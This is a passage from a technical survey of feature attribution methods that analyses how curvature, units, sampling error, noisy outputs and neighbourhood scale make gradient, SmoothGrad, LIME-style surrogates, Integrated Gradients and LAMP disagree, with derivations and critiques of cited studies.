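| 0.3 | (−0.5, 0.5) | tie | (1, 0.5) |
| 0.4 | (−1, 0.5) | x₁ | (1, 0.5) |

At t = 0.4 the ranking by size matches the gradient's again, but the weight on x₁ has the wrong sign. A comparison based only on the sizes of the weights would count this as agreement.

The disagreement of kt/2 matches the leading term. The downward step averages the partial derivative for x₁ over the segment from −t to 0, whose center is t/2 from the origin. Multiplying this distance by the curvature k gives kt/2. The upper bound is also kt/2, so the bound is exact here.

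An upward step gives 1 + kt/2 instead, so x₁ stays first however large the step is. The central difference is the mean of the upward and downward results, which is 1. With leave-one-out, the reference value determines the direction of the step. Two people with the same feature value could get different rankings if one auditor uses a low reference and another uses a high one, even when both references are equally far from that value.

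### One-sided steps and skewed noise

Leave-one-out divided by its step converges to the gradient for any f that is differentiable at x, since this is just the definition of a partial derivative. We can also bound the error. Lowering feature j by t gives the average of ∂f/∂xⱼ over a segment of length t. If the gradient is L-Lipschitz, a point at distance s along the segment contributes an error of at most Ls, and averaging this from 0 to t gives

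error in weight j ≤ Lt/2.

The leading term of the error is −(t/2)Hⱼⱼ. For the cubic at 1, adding this term to the gradient of 3 gives 2.70 with a reference of 0.9 and 2.97 with a reference of 0.99, close to the earlier values of 2.71 and 2.97. The error shrinks in proportion to the step t, whereas the centered smoothing bias shrinks with the square of σ.

Leave-one-out moves one feature at a time, so only the diagonal of H appears in this leading term. For f = x₁x₂ at (1, 1), leave-one-out gives weights of (1, 1) at every step size, the same as the gradient. A Gaussian surrogate centered at (0.7, 0.7) gives (0.7, 0.7), because shifting x₂ changes the slope in x₁. Strong interactions can therefore make leave-one-out and an off-center surrogate disagree even when the diagonal of H is zero.

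The difference in centers also explains why LIME's default width, in a table of 12 features, gave the parabola (t − 1)² a slope of −1.48 instead of 2. The merged Gaussian was centered 1.74 below x and the curvature was 2, so the slopes differed by 2 × 1.74 = 3.48.

Noise with mean zero isn't always enough to remove this kind of error from a surrogate. For the quadratic example with independent noise of mean zero and variance σ² on each feature, the least-squares weight on x₁ is

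1 + (k/2) E[z₁³]/σ².

The third moment E[z₁³] is zero for symmetric noise but not for skewed noise. If z₁ is an exponential variable shifted to have mean zero, the third moment is 2σ³ and the surrogate's weight is 1 + kσ. With k = 10 and σ = 0.1, the surrogate gives 2, while both the gradient and the averaged gradient give 1. The surrogate differs because least squares takes a weighted average of the derivatives, and that weighting is not centered at x even though the sample mean is. Someone who draws perturbations from real data, such as incomes, could easily introduce this error by centering the draws and assuming that this makes them symmetric.

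### Disagreement about units

Some disagreement remains however small the neighborhood is, because the methods measure different quantities. The gradient gives the change in f per unit change in a feature. Gradient × Input multiplies each partial derivative by the feature's value, which gives a contribution in the units of the output. For example, f = x₁ + 0.5x₂ has no curvature, but at (0.2, 1) its gradient is (1, 0.5) and Gradient × Input gives (0.2, 0.5), so the two methods rank the features in opposite order.

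Integrated Gradients also computes contributions. It averages the gradient along the straight line from a reference r to x, then multiplies each entry by xⱼ − rⱼ. On the linear model above, with r = (0, 0), it gives (0.2, 0.5) too. Moving r halfway toward x halves both entries to (0.1, 0.25), and moving it closer shrinks them further without changing their ratio. To compare the result with the gradient, we have to divide each entry by xⱼ − rⱼ.

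Han and colleagues list five methods that have the scale of gradient times input on continuous data: Integrated Gradients, Gradient × Input, occlusion, LIME with masks, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by regression. They explain that the multiplication by the input arises because these methods give the linear model the multiplier or mask but give f the altered feature values. Giving the altered values to both would turn Integrated Gradients into a plain average of gradients and Gradient × Input into the gradient.

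A more general theorem applies to methods that report contributions. Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, consider methods with three properties. The attributions add up to f(x) − f(r), a feature that never affects the output gets zero, and the attribution of a sum of models is the sum of their attributions. For a smooth f, any such method gives the gradient times (x − r), entry by entry, plus a remainder. With inputs between 0 and 1, they bound the length of the remainder by

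K L d/2,

where L is the largest curvature over the whole range of inputs and K measures how strongly the attribution responds to a change in the model's outputs. On a linear model the remainder is zero. All these methods then agree with one another, and all of them disagree with the gradient unless every feature is exactly one unit above its reference.

The bound assumes that K is finite. This holds for Shapley values computed with a fixed reference, because they combine a finite number of outputs. It doesn't hold for Integrated Gradients, although Taimeskhanov and Garreau present the theorem as a generalization of earlier findings about methods including that one. For example, the outputs of the model sin(N²(x₁ − x₂))/N are never larger than 1/N, but with r = (0, 0) and x = (1, 1), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a value of N. The bound from moving neighborhoods does apply to this method.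 After dividing out xⱼ − rⱼ, its weights differ from the gradient by at most L‖x − r‖/2, which shrinks as the reference approaches x.

### Agreement measured on tabular data

Han and colleagues tested their classification on two datasets. The World Health Organization (WHO) dataset contains 2,938 yearly country records, with 20 features for predicting life expectancy. The HELOC dataset contains 9,871 applications for home equity credit, with 24 features for predicting whether the applicant will fall seriously behind on payments. For each dataset, they trained a linear or logistic regression and three small neural networks with three, five and eight hidden layers. The networks used smooth tanh units for WHO and ReLU units for HELOC.

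In their first experiment, they explained 100 random test points with seven methods, using 1,000 perturbations for the methods that need them. They computed each explanation twice, once with the standard software library and once by fitting a linear model over the neighborhood they assign to that method in their theory. They measured the L1 distance between explanations, which is the sum of the absolute differences between weights, and the cosine distance, which ignores overall size.

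The closest pairs were two versions of the same method. Across methods, the explanations fell into two clusters, one with SmoothGrad and the plain gradient, and the other with LIME, KernelSHAP, occlusion, Integrated Gradients and Gradient × Input. The fitted version of SmoothGrad converged to the gradient in the plots as the noise shrank.

These experiments measured agreement between methods, but the clusters match the two groups of units. A second experiment, on linear regression, supports the view that units explain much of the separation. SmoothGrad and the gradient recovered the regression weights, while the other five methods recovered the weights times the input. Curvature can't explain this difference, because a linear regression has none.

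The convergence experiment also did not test whether a surrogate fitted to outputs converges. The fitted version of SmoothGrad matched a linear model to the gradients of f, not to its outputs, and C-LIME was not among the seven methods, so the experiment compared averaged gradients with a single gradient. The networks may also have had little curvature, in which case close agreement would not be surprising. Their accuracy on HELOC was 0.75, compared with 0.74 for logistic regression, and their test error on the WHO data was only about 17 percent below that of linear regression.

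Units also affect which explanation looks better in a test. In a third experiment, Han and colleagues altered the features that each method ranked as least important, either by setting them to zero or by adding Gaussian noise. Methods that report contributions did best when features were set to zero, and the gradient and SmoothGrad did best with noise. On a linear model, setting feature j to zero changes the output by the feature's contribution, wⱼxⱼ, while adding noise of a fixed size changes it in proportion to the gradient, wⱼ.

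### Replacement choices in flood detection

Changing only one setting of a perturbation method can change its explanation. Schlegel and Hänsch (2026), in *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI*, studied a network that marks flooded areas in 512 by 512 pixel satellite radar images. They used leave-one-out with patches as features, replacing one patch at a time and recording the average drop in the predicted class probability elsewhere in the area being explained. They varied the patch's width (8, 32 or 128 pixels), its shape, and what replaced it.

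The scores shrank with the patch, as we would expect even from a linear model, because a patch 8 pixels wide changes only 1/256 as many pixels as one 128 pixels wide. This shrinkage isn't evidence of convergence to the gradient. Each pixel in a smaller patch still changes by the full distance to its replacement value, so the limit is leave-one-out for a single pixel. This would approach a derivative only if the replacement values also moved closer to the original ones.

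The choice of replacement had a larger effect because it could reverse the signs of the scores. In one group of images with large areas of water, replacing patches with the average background value made water look helpful to the prediction and background look harmful. Shuffling the pixels within each patch reversed both results. In another group, water got mostly positive scores when patches were replaced with the image's minimum value, but negative scores when they were replaced with the background average.

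A Taylor expansion suggests one reason. If the replacement moves the image by v, the drop in the output is

f(x) − f(x + v) = −∇f(x)·v − ½ vᵀHv − …

Water is dark in radar images, so replacing a patch of water with the background average brightens it, and replacing it with the minimum darkens it. The two replacements therefore move the image in roughly opposite directions. Reversing v reverses the sign of the first term, so even a linear model would give opposite scores. The curvature term keeps its sign when v reverses, so with large steps the two scores needn't be equal in size. Schlegel and Hänsch didn't compute gradients, so their results don't show how much of the disagreement comes from direction and how much from curvature.

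Schlegel and Hänsch also tested the maps by deleting regions in order of relevance and tracking the quality of the predicted water mask. A good ranking should make the quality collapse early and then level off or even recover, which gives a medium area under the curve. Maps based on the minimum value usually scored above 0.7 because the quality fell slowly until late in the deletion. Maps based on pixel shuffling scored near 0.3 in three groups of images and near 0.7 in the other two. The quality did collapse early in the three low-scoring groups, but Schlegel and Hänsch suspect this may be coincidental, because shuffling a small stretch of water mainly destroys its boundary. They don't say which replacement is best.

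### Lowering the curvature of the model

Training a model with less curvature also reduces the bound, but the amount of curvature is hard to judge on its own. Multiplying f by ten multiplies both the gradient and H by ten. The disagreement grows tenfold with H, but no ranking changes. In the quadratic example, the ranking still flips at the same step.

Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, therefore divide the size of H by the length of the gradient, plus a small constant to avoid dividing by zero. They call the ratio normalized curvature and use it to bound the relative change in the gradient between nearby inputs. A bound of this kind follows from a short argument. If the ratio is at most c everywhere (leaving out the small constant), the length of the gradient can grow by a factor of at most exp(cs) over a distance s. The curvature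 there is at most c times that length, and adding it up over a distance r gives

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ (exp(cr) − 1)‖∇f(x)‖, where r = ‖δ‖.

When cr is small, the relative change is at most about cr. For example, with c = 2, moving the input by 0.05 changes the gradient by at most about 11 percent of its length.

To lower normalized curvature, Srinivas and colleagues replace the ReLU with a smooth curve with an adjustable parameter β. The curve approaches a ReLU when β is large and a straight line when β is near zero. Training penalizes β, and the design also limits how much each layer can stretch its input. They report much lower curvature and more stable gradients than in standard networks, with similar accuracy.

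*Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026) analyzes the simplest case, a single-layer model h(w·x) with activation function h. Its gradient is h′(w·x)w, so the Hessian is h″(w·x)wwᵀ, whose size is |h″|‖w‖². A smoother activation or smaller weights therefore reduce the curvature. Halving w divides the curvature by about four but also roughly halves the gradient, so the normalized curvature only halves.

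Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) argue in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization* that training with a large learning rate, close to the point of instability, also steers a network toward solutions with lower curvature in the input. They measured how far a small, deliberately chosen change to an image could turn the direction of its explanation, while penalizing changes in the network's output, on a scale from 0 (no change) to about 2. The results below are for the plain gradient on Imagenette, a small image dataset.

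| Training | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |
| Explicit penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Smoother activation, swapped in after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |

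The large learning rate did about as well as the explicit penalty, which made training around four times slower. Sensitivity is not enough on its own, because replacing the activation after training (last row) gave ResNet50 perfectly stable explanations but reduced its accuracy to chance.

These three papers study the stability of individual methods, not agreement between methods. Stability compares one method's explanations at x and x + δ, which use neighborhoods of the same shape with different centers, so the leading term of their difference is Hδ. Agreement between the gradient and a centered surrogate depends on how H changes, through (σ²/2)∇(Δf). For 50t², the gradient and C-LIME agree perfectly in expectation, but both change by 10 when t moves by 0.1. Low curvature throughout the region limits both kinds of difference, so these training methods should also improve agreement between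 methods, measured in the same units, although a low sensitivity score doesn't measure that agreement.

Stability under one method also doesn't guarantee stability under another. In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) compared explanations of 2,430 chest X-rays before and after fine-tuning three networks. They measured how much the highlighted regions overlapped, where 1 means complete overlap. With LayerCAM, a method that combines gradients with a network's internal feature maps, InceptionV3 scored 0.777 and DenseNet201 scored 0.699. With Grad-CAM++, a related method, InceptionV3 scored lower than DenseNet201, at 0.643 compared with 0.690. These scores measure changes across training, not across inputs, so they don't test the bound.

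### Training explanations to agree

Schwarzschild, Cembalest and colleagues (2023), in *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem*, measured agreement between methods. They added a term to the training loss that rewards correlation between the gradient and Integrated Gradients, in both raw values and ranks. They expected this to make the model more linear, because the gradient at x would then have to resemble the average gradient along a path to x.

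On a California housing dataset with seven features, they counted how often two methods agreed about which of two features mattered more. Agreement between the gradient and Integrated Gradients rose from 87 to 96 percent on new data. Agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME, which the training didn't target, rose from 56 to 79 percent. Random rankings would agree half the time, so the original 56 percent was only slightly better than chance. On another dataset, about electricity prices, the training reduced accuracy by less than two percentage points.

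They also added random features to the data and measured how often any ranked among the top five, because higher agreement is useful only if the explanations remain informative. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8 to 9.1 percent, compared with more than 98 percent for random rankings. For SmoothGrad on a bank marketing dataset, it fell from 43.1 percent to less than 1 percent.

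Another result from Schwarzschild and colleagues seems to contradict the link between curvature and disagreement. They trained other networks with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. This made the networks more linear by about as much as consensus training did, but agreement between methods hardly improved. They conclude that linearity alone isn't enough to make the methods agree.

Their measure of linearity may explain part of this. They fitted a linear function to the model's outputs on planes through the data and recorded the average absolute error. Halving all the outputs would halve this error without changing any ranking, and weight decay tends to shrink outputs. Normalized curvature would have been a fairer measure.

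Differences in units may explain the remaining disagreement. Standard Integrated Gradients multiplies by xⱼ − rⱼ, so it can rank features differently from the gradient even on a linear model. Making a network more linear can't remove that difference. Consensus training penalizes it directly, so the network can learn weights for which the two rankings match. This may be why consensus training succeeded where weight decay did not.

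## Sampling error, noisy outputs and the choice of scale

Even when C-LIME and SmoothGrad have the same expected value, their explanations differ in a finite sample. Agarwal and colleagues proved bounds that suggest a smaller neighborhood needs many more samples, so approximating the gradient closely would take a lot of computation. Their experiments suggest that it needs fewer, in which case shrinking σ would reduce both the smoothing bias and the sampling error.

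### Bounds that grow and experiments that don't

Their Proposition 1 covers SmoothGrad and assumes that the length of the gradient never exceeds some number G. SmoothGrad's explanation is then within ε of its expected value, with probability at least 1 − η, if

n ≥ C (G/ε)² ln(d/η),

where C is a constant that they don't specify. The scale σ doesn't appear, so this bound is the same for every neighborhood. (Their proof limits the error of each feature to ε/√d, which would take about d times as many samples. A concentration inequality for vectors gives the result as stated.)

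Theorem 3 covers C-LIME and assumes that the outputs of f lie between −1 and 1. The same guarantee now requires

n ≥ C d ln(d/η)/m², where m is the smallest of εσ², εσ³/‖x‖, ‖x‖ and 1/σ².

For a fixed x and a small σ, the smallest of the four is εσ³/‖x‖, so the bound grows as 1/σ⁶ and halving σ multiplies it by 64. Suppose there are 15 standardized features, ‖x‖ is √15, and we want an error of at most 0.1 with 95 percent probability. The bound is then about 128,000 C samples at σ = 1 and 128 billion C samples at σ = 0.1.

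The experiments used three datasets. The first was simulated, with 1,000 points in two clusters and two features. The second covered 10,503 Polish companies, with 15 features for predicting bankruptcy, and the third covered 12,330 online shopping sessions, with 11 features for predicting a purchase. For each dataset, Agarwal and colleagues trained a network with two layers of 10 units. They then explained every test point with both methods at a variance of 1 and averaged the L1 distance between the explanations. The distance fell as the number of perturbations rose, and the methods nearly agreed with about 100 perturbations.

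Agarwal and colleagues then repeated the bankruptcy experiment with variances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1. The two methods converged faster at the smaller variances, the opposite of what Theorem 3 suggests. They suspected that the mismatch came from their proof, which uses worst-case bounds on quantities such as the inverse of the sampled covariance matrix.

The figure of 100 perturbations shouldn't be taken as a general rule. The L1 distance wasn't divided by the size of the explanations, and a confident classifier has small gradients at most inputs. On the simulated clusters, where the network was 99.5 percent accurate, both methods may have returned weights near zero for most points, which would make them look close even with few samples.

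LIME needs far more perturbations on long texts. *Global explainability of a deep abstaining classifier* (2025) describes using LIME on pathology reports of up to 3,000 tokens. With the default of 5,000 perturbations, a report's explanation changed from run to run. Stable results required about 50,000, which raised the computing time from a few seconds to a few minutes per report. Text LIME deletes whole words, so a user can't reduce the error by making the perturbations smaller.

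### Sampling error on a smooth model

We can derive the sampling error for small σ from a Taylor expansion. Close to x, the gradient at x + z is approximately ∇f(x) + Hz, so SmoothGrad's error is H times the average of the n displacements. Each entry of that average has a standard deviation of σ/√n. The typical (root-mean-square) length of the error is therefore

σ|H|_F/√n,

where |H|_F, the Frobenius norm, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of H.

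For C-LIME, we expand the output instead: f(x + z) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·z + ½zᵀHz. Least squares with an intercept recovers the first two terms exactly from any d + 1 samples in general position. The error comes from the quadratic term, which in a finite sample happens to correlate with the displacements. Let q(z) be this term minus its average. For n much larger than d, C-LIME's error is approximately

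(1/(nσ²)) Σ zᵢ q(zᵢ),

and its mean squared length is E[‖z‖² q(z)²]/(nσ⁴). To compute the expectation, rotate the axes so that H is diagonal. Each squared diagonal entry then contributes σ⁶(d + 4)/2, and the cross terms average to zero. C-LIME's typical error is therefore

σ|H|_F √((d + 4)/(2n)).

With d features, C-LIME's error is √((d + 4)/2) times SmoothGrad's, or about 1.6 times for one feature, 3.1 times for 15 and 7.2 times for 100. C-LIME's error is larger because each query returns one number, while each gradient SmoothGrad uses contains d numbers. For the cubic at t = 1 with σ = 0.1 and 50 samples, the typical errors are 0.085 for SmoothGrad and 0.13 for C-LIME.

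Both errors are proportional to σ, so a smaller neighborhood needs fewer samples. To reach an error of ε, C-LIME needs about (d + 4)σ²|H|_F²/(2ε²) samples, and dividing σ by 10 divides this number by 100. The formulas also explain Agarwal and colleagues' finding that SmoothGrad converged faster than C-LIME. They aren't exact at a variance of 1, where a network is unlikely to be close to quadratic, but they correctly predict which method converges faster.

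In the same experiments, a less accurate bankruptcy network, trained for 16 epochs instead of 60, also converged more slowly. Under the formulas, a larger Hessian would explain this, but nobody measured the Hessians of the two networks.

Scale times curvature therefore determines how much SmoothGrad and C-LIME disagree in a finite sample, even when their expected values are equal. With separate samples, the typical distance between their explanations is σ|H|_F √((d + 6)/(2n)). With shared samples, their errors partly cancel and d + 6 becomes d + 2. For example, the parabola 50t² has no smoothing bias at any scale, but its Hessian is 100, so with σ = 0.1 and 100 samples, SmoothGrad is typically off by 1 and C-LIME by 1.6.

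Drawing the perturbations in opposite pairs, z and −z, removes this part of the error. The displacements then average to exactly zero, so SmoothGrad's error from Hz vanishes. The quadratic term has the same value at z and −z, so it doesn't affect the slope of C-LIME's fitted line. Both methods become exact on the parabola with a single pair, while on other smooth models the remaining error shrinks with σ² instead of σ.

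None of this applies to a fit that draws samples widely and then narrows a kernel, because fewer and fewer of its samples count.

### Where the bound's growth comes from

Changing σ cannot make C-LIME's covariance matrix meaningfully harder to invert. If we divide every displacement by σ, the regression inputs are standard Gaussian draws for any σ, and dividing the fitted slopes by σ returns them to the original units. So σ can affect relative accuracy only through the outputs, which become more nearly linear as σ shrinks if the model is smooth.

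The proof of Theorem 3 does not account for this because it uses the formula for a fit through the origin, which is also why the factor ‖x‖ appears in the bound. When the fit has an intercept, switching from degrees Celsius to kelvins changes x but not the slopes or their errors. In Theorem 3, the same switch changes the required number of samples, and the bound is infinite at x = 0.

Without an intercept, the constant f(x) stays in the sums. The average of z f(x + z) over n samples has an error of about |f(x)|σ/√n for each feature, and dividing by σ² gives |f(x)|/(σ√n). The proof also bounds the errors in the vector of products a f(a) and in the matrix of products aaᵀ separately, then adds the bounds. In a real fit, both errors come from the same samples and can cancel. For example, when f is linear and passes through the origin, even the fit without an intercept is exact once the sample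 is large enough. The factor of σ³ comes from the matrix, where the proof multiplies a fluctuation proportional to σ by 1/σ² twice.

The bound's 1/σ² entry makes the required number of samples grow as σ⁴ at large σ, but the step in the proof that involves σ alone requires a number proportional to 1/σ⁴.

For some estimators, the error does grow as 1/σ. A surrogate fitted to displacements without an intercept has an error of about |f(x)|√d/(σ√n). Berahas and colleagues describe the same problem in derivative-free optimization, where averaging f(x + σu)u/σ over standard Gaussian draws u gives an estimate whose variance grows without bound as σ goes to zero. Subtracting f(x) from each output fixes this and requires one extra query.

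Subtracting f(x) still leaves this estimator with an error that doesn't depend on σ, because it divides by the known variance σ² instead of the variance of the actual draws. For a linear f with slopes a, Berahas and colleagues calculated a mean squared error of (d + 1)‖a‖²/n, so the typical error relative to the true slopes is √((d + 1)/n). They simulated the sum of 32 features 10,000 times. With 128 perturbations, the relative error was below one half only about half the time, consistent with the formula's typical error of 0.51. Reducing it to 10 percent would take 3,300 perturbations, whereas least squares with an intercept recovers the slopes exactly from 33.

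The basic estimate of Luo and colleagues also subtracts f(x) and divides by a known covariance. They give its error as proportional to √(d/n) divided by the smallest variance of the noise in any direction. For independent noise, the error grows no faster than 1/σ as σ shrinks if the outputs are bounded, and it levels off at the relative error above if f is smooth, so their rate of 1/σ² is too pessimistic. To address the slow convergence, they penalize differences between the weights of neighboring pixels, which reduces the number of queries needed if the true explanation consists of a few uniform regions.

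### Noisy outputs

So far we have assumed that the outputs of f are exact. Suppose instead that f is the probability that a language model answers yes to a question, and that we estimate it from 100 sampled answers per query. If the true probability is 0.5, each estimate has a standard deviation of 0.05. Let τ be the standard deviation of this sampling noise, which we assume is independent across queries.

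A slope is a change in output divided by a change in input. Shrinking the neighborhood reduces the changes in f but not the noise, so the noise takes up more of what the surrogate sees. In C-LIME, noise adds a variance of about τ²/(nσ²) to each weight, and the total over all features is

dτ²/(nσ²).

With Gaussian perturbations, the exact denominator is (n − d − 2)σ², which matters only when n isn't much larger than d. A smaller neighborhood now needs more samples, and halving σ quadruples the required number.

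Berahas and colleagues bound the variance of their estimator by a sum with the same structure. One term depends on the gradient but not on σ, a second grows with curvature and σ², and a third is proportional to the squared noise divided by σ². C-LIME has no counterpart to the first term because least squares fits the linear part exactly.

Rounding errors behave much like independent noise if the perturbations change the output by several rounding steps. With smaller perturbations, most outputs round to the same number and the estimated slope approaches zero. For example, suppose that f = sin(3t) is reported to two decimals. Around t = 0, the rounded output jumps at t ≈ ±0.0017. By the formula for jumps, C-LIME's expected slope at t = 0 is 2.0 for σ = 0.001 and 0.06 for σ = 0.0005, while the true slope is 3. More samples can't correct this, because repeating a query gives the same rounded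 output.

Luo and colleagues warn that if σ is too small, the network's predictions don't change and the explanation is near zero. This is true when outputs are rounded, but not for a smooth model with exact outputs, because the small changes in output are divided by equally small changes in input. They chose σ of about 0.02 by trying perturbations of various sizes on many images, looking for ones large enough to change the predicted probabilities but too small to alter the image much.

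### Balancing noise against smoothing bias

With noisy outputs, a small σ increases the noise in the slopes and a large σ increases the smoothing bias. For small σ the bias is σ²B/2, where B is the length of the gradient of the Laplacian at x. If n is large enough that we can ignore the sampling error from curvature, the expected squared error of C-LIME is

σ⁴B²/4 + dτ²/(nσ²).

Setting the derivative with respect to σ to zero gives the best scale:

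σ⁶ = 2dτ²/(nB²).

For f = sin(3x₁) + x₂ at the origin, B is 27. With τ = 0.05 and 1,000 queries, the best scale is about 0.049. The table lists the errors from the two sources at different scales, with the square root of the sum of their squares in the last column.

| σ | Smoothing bias | Typical error from noise | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.112 | 0.112 |
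| 0.049 | 0.032 | 0.046 | 0.056 |
| 0.1 | 0.132 | 0.022 | 0.134 |
| 0.2 | 0.494 | 0.011 | 0.494 |

Choosing σ five times too small increases the error here about as much as choosing it two and a half times too large. The best σ falls slowly as the number of queries grows. With 64 times as many queries, the best σ is half as large, and the combined error falls by a factor of four. At a fixed σ, the error from noise would fall by a factor of eight, but the bias would not change.

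If B is zero, as for a quadratic, the formula puts no upper limit on σ. The sampling error from curvature then sets the limit. Adding it to the noise gives a total variance of

(d + 4)σ²|H|_F²/(2n) + dτ²/(nσ²),

which is smallest when σ⁴ = 2dτ²/((d + 4)|H|_F²). The number of queries drops out. For f = t² with τ = 0.05, the best σ is about 0.13 whether we make 100 queries or a million.

A user doesn't know B or τ in advance but can estimate both. Repeating the query at x several times gives an estimate of τ, if the noise is drawn afresh each time. Fitting the surrogate at σ and 2σ, as for extrapolation, gives an estimate of the bias at σ, which is about a third of the difference between the two sets of slopes. With noisy outputs, this estimate is useful only if the difference is larger than its sampling error.

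Central differences approximate the gradient of an exact, smooth function more efficiently than C-LIME, but they can lose this advantage when the outputs are noisy. If we split n queries equally among the d features, the total variance from noise is d²τ²/(nσ²), which is d times C-LIME's at the same σ. This is because each query in a central difference moves only one feature, while each Gaussian perturbation provides information about all of them. A central difference can match C-LIME's noise by taking steps √d times as long, but its leading bias then grows by a factor of d. With 15 features and no interactions, that bias is five times C-LIME's. If the curvature along each feature changes with the others, central differences can still have the smaller bias, because C-LIME's bias includes the sum of those changes and theirs does not.

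The balance changes again if the errors don't average out. Berahas and colleagues assume only that each output is off by at most e, perhaps because a simulation stops before it fully converges. For central differences, they bound the error in the gradient by √d(Mσ²/6 + e/σ), where M limits how fast the Hessian changes. The bound is smallest at σ = (3e/M)^(1/3). For the sine with e = 0.05, this scale is about 0.18 and the bound is 0.60. Extra queries can't reduce the bound, so σ has to stay large.

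### Estimating how many more samples to draw

*Reliable Post hoc Explanations* (2020) proposes a way to choose n while computing an explanation. Its method, BayesLIME, fits a linear surrogate to a few initial perturbations and measures how far the outputs are from the surrogate's predictions. It uses these residuals, the average sample weight and the width of uncertainty interval the user wants to estimate how many more perturbations to draw. The residuals reflect both noise and curvature, so the user doesn't need to know either.

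An interval based on the average squared residual is too narrow when curvature causes the residuals, because distant samples then have the largest residuals and also affect the slope most. By the formulas above, the true variance for equally weighted Gaussian samples with d features is (d + 4)/d times the variance used to compute the interval, which is 5 times for one feature and 1.27 times for 15.

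A narrow interval also doesn't mean the weights are close to the gradient. For the sine at σ = 0.5, more samples would narrow the interval around 0.97, while the gradient is 3.

Choosing the perturbations more carefully can also reduce the number of queries needed. *Informative Perturbation Selection for Uncertainty-Aware Post-hoc Explanations* (2026) presents EAGLE, which picks perturbations that are close to x and informative about the slopes that are still most uncertain. The number of queries sufficient for a given error grows in proportion to d and to the inverse square of that error. C-LIME's noise formula, dτ²/(nσ²), implies the same dependence.

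### LAMP and the radius for language models

In *LAMP*, Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026) fit local surrogates to language models, whose outputs are noisy and whose gradients users usually can't access. LAMP prompts a model to classify a text, report a probability and list the factors behind its answer, with a numerical importance for each. It collects 50 factors over ten requests and has the model merge them into five. It then randomly changes the five importance values and prompts the model for a new probability, given the text and the changed values. After 50 such queries, it fits a linear model that predicts the probability from the importance values. The slopes describe how the reported probability responds to the stated factors, but they don't establish that those factors caused the original answer.

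LAMP multiplies each importance value by a random number between 1 − δ and 1 + δ. To choose the radius δ, Chen and colleagues minimize

|H|_F²δ⁴/36 + τ²/(nδᵈ),

which gives

δ = (9dτ²/(n|H|_F²))^(1/(4 + d)).

The first term is the bias from curvature, and the second is the variance from noise. With five factors, halving the radius multiplies the second term by 32. For C-LIME, halving σ multiplies the variance by only four.

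The difference comes from how they derived the variance. They considered the slope too complicated to analyze directly, so they used the variance of a local average as an analogy. Their derivation spreads n points over a fixed region and keeps those within δ. The number kept is proportional to nδᵈ, so the variance of the average output is proportional to τ²/(nδᵈ). This is correct for the level of f estimated from a fixed cloud of points, but LAMP draws all 50 perturbations inside the chosen radius and reports slopes.

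Saidi and Kuchibhotla (2026) prove a theorem for the fixed-cloud case in *Locally Linear Generalized Single Index Regression*. They estimate a level and a direction from the data points within a small radius δ of x. The variance of the level is proportional to 1/(nδᵈ), as is the variance of the linear coefficients, which they fit to displacements divided by δ. Converting these coefficients back to ordinary slopes multiplies their variance by 1/δ², making it proportional to 1/(nδᵈ⁺²).

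| Estimate | Where the samples come from | Variance from noise is proportional to | Effect of halving δ when d = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | n new draws within δ | 1/n | none |
| Level | points within δ of a fixed cloud | 1/(nδᵈ) | 32 times |
| Slope | n new draws within δ | 1/(nδ²) | 4 times |
| Slope | points within δ of a fixed cloud | 1/(nδᵈ⁺²) | 128 times |

Statisticians usually have to work with a fixed cloud of points because they can't collect new data near x. Someone explaining a model can query it anywhere, and so can avoid the rapid growth with d. LAMP's sampling procedure has this advantage, although its formula as written gives it up.

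LAMP uses a fixed cloud of perturbations at one stage, where Chen and colleagues discard any that fall outside the calculated radius. The number of remaining points then scales as nδᵈ, but the variance of the slopes still has the extra factor of 1/δ².

The bias term also concerns the level. Curvature shifts the average output over a symmetric neighborhood but doesn't bias the slopes. Even for the level, the term can be too small. Chen and colleagues replace the squared sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries with |H|_F² and call this conservative, but the correct upper bound is d|H|_F². For new draws, the squared bias of the slopes is b²δ⁴, where b depends on third derivatives, and the variance from noise is 3dτ²/(nδ²). The best radius is then given by

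δ⁶ = 3dτ²/(2nb²).

In LAMP's formula, the exponent for five factors is 1/9 instead of 1/6. The formula overstates the noise from a small radius, which favors a large radius, but it also penalizes harmless curvature, which favors a small one. Whether the two mistakes offset each other depends on the model.

Chen and colleagues tested LAMP on film reviews, on prompts that look harmful but may not be, and on hateful text, using GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large. Discarding perturbations outside the calculated radius raised the average R² by 0.01 to 0.16 in all 12 combinations of model and dataset. This removed, on average, no more than about 4 of the 50 points, so the experiment hardly tests whether the formula finds the best radius. R² also measures how well the line fits the outputs, so a higher value doesn't show that the slopes are more accurate.

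The average R² values ranged from 0.16 to 0.42. A regression of pure noise on five factors with 50 samples has an expected R² of about 0.10, so the lowest values are not far above chance. Chen and colleagues attribute low values to texts the model is confident about, where the probability barely responds to the importance values. As evidence, they report a higher R² for probabilities between 0.2 and 0.8. For GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews, R² was 0.59 in this range and 0.39 outside it.

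Flatness may explain a low R², but it also makes the slopes less certain. If the factors vary equally and the residuals are mostly noise, the typical error of the slopes, relative to their total size, is about

√(d(1 − R²)/(nR²)).

For an R² of 0.26, typical of these results, the error is about half the size of the slopes. The actual error is probably larger, because a sample R² tends to overstate the true R².

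The surrogates did better at predicting the models' probabilities for rewritten texts. Their average squared error was between 0.004 and 0.076, compared with 0.12 to 0.36 for always predicting 0.5. But a surrogate with poor slopes can still do well on this test if it gets the level right and the rewritten text is similar to the original. A baseline that reused the model's probability for the original text would have shown how much the slopes contribute, but none was included.

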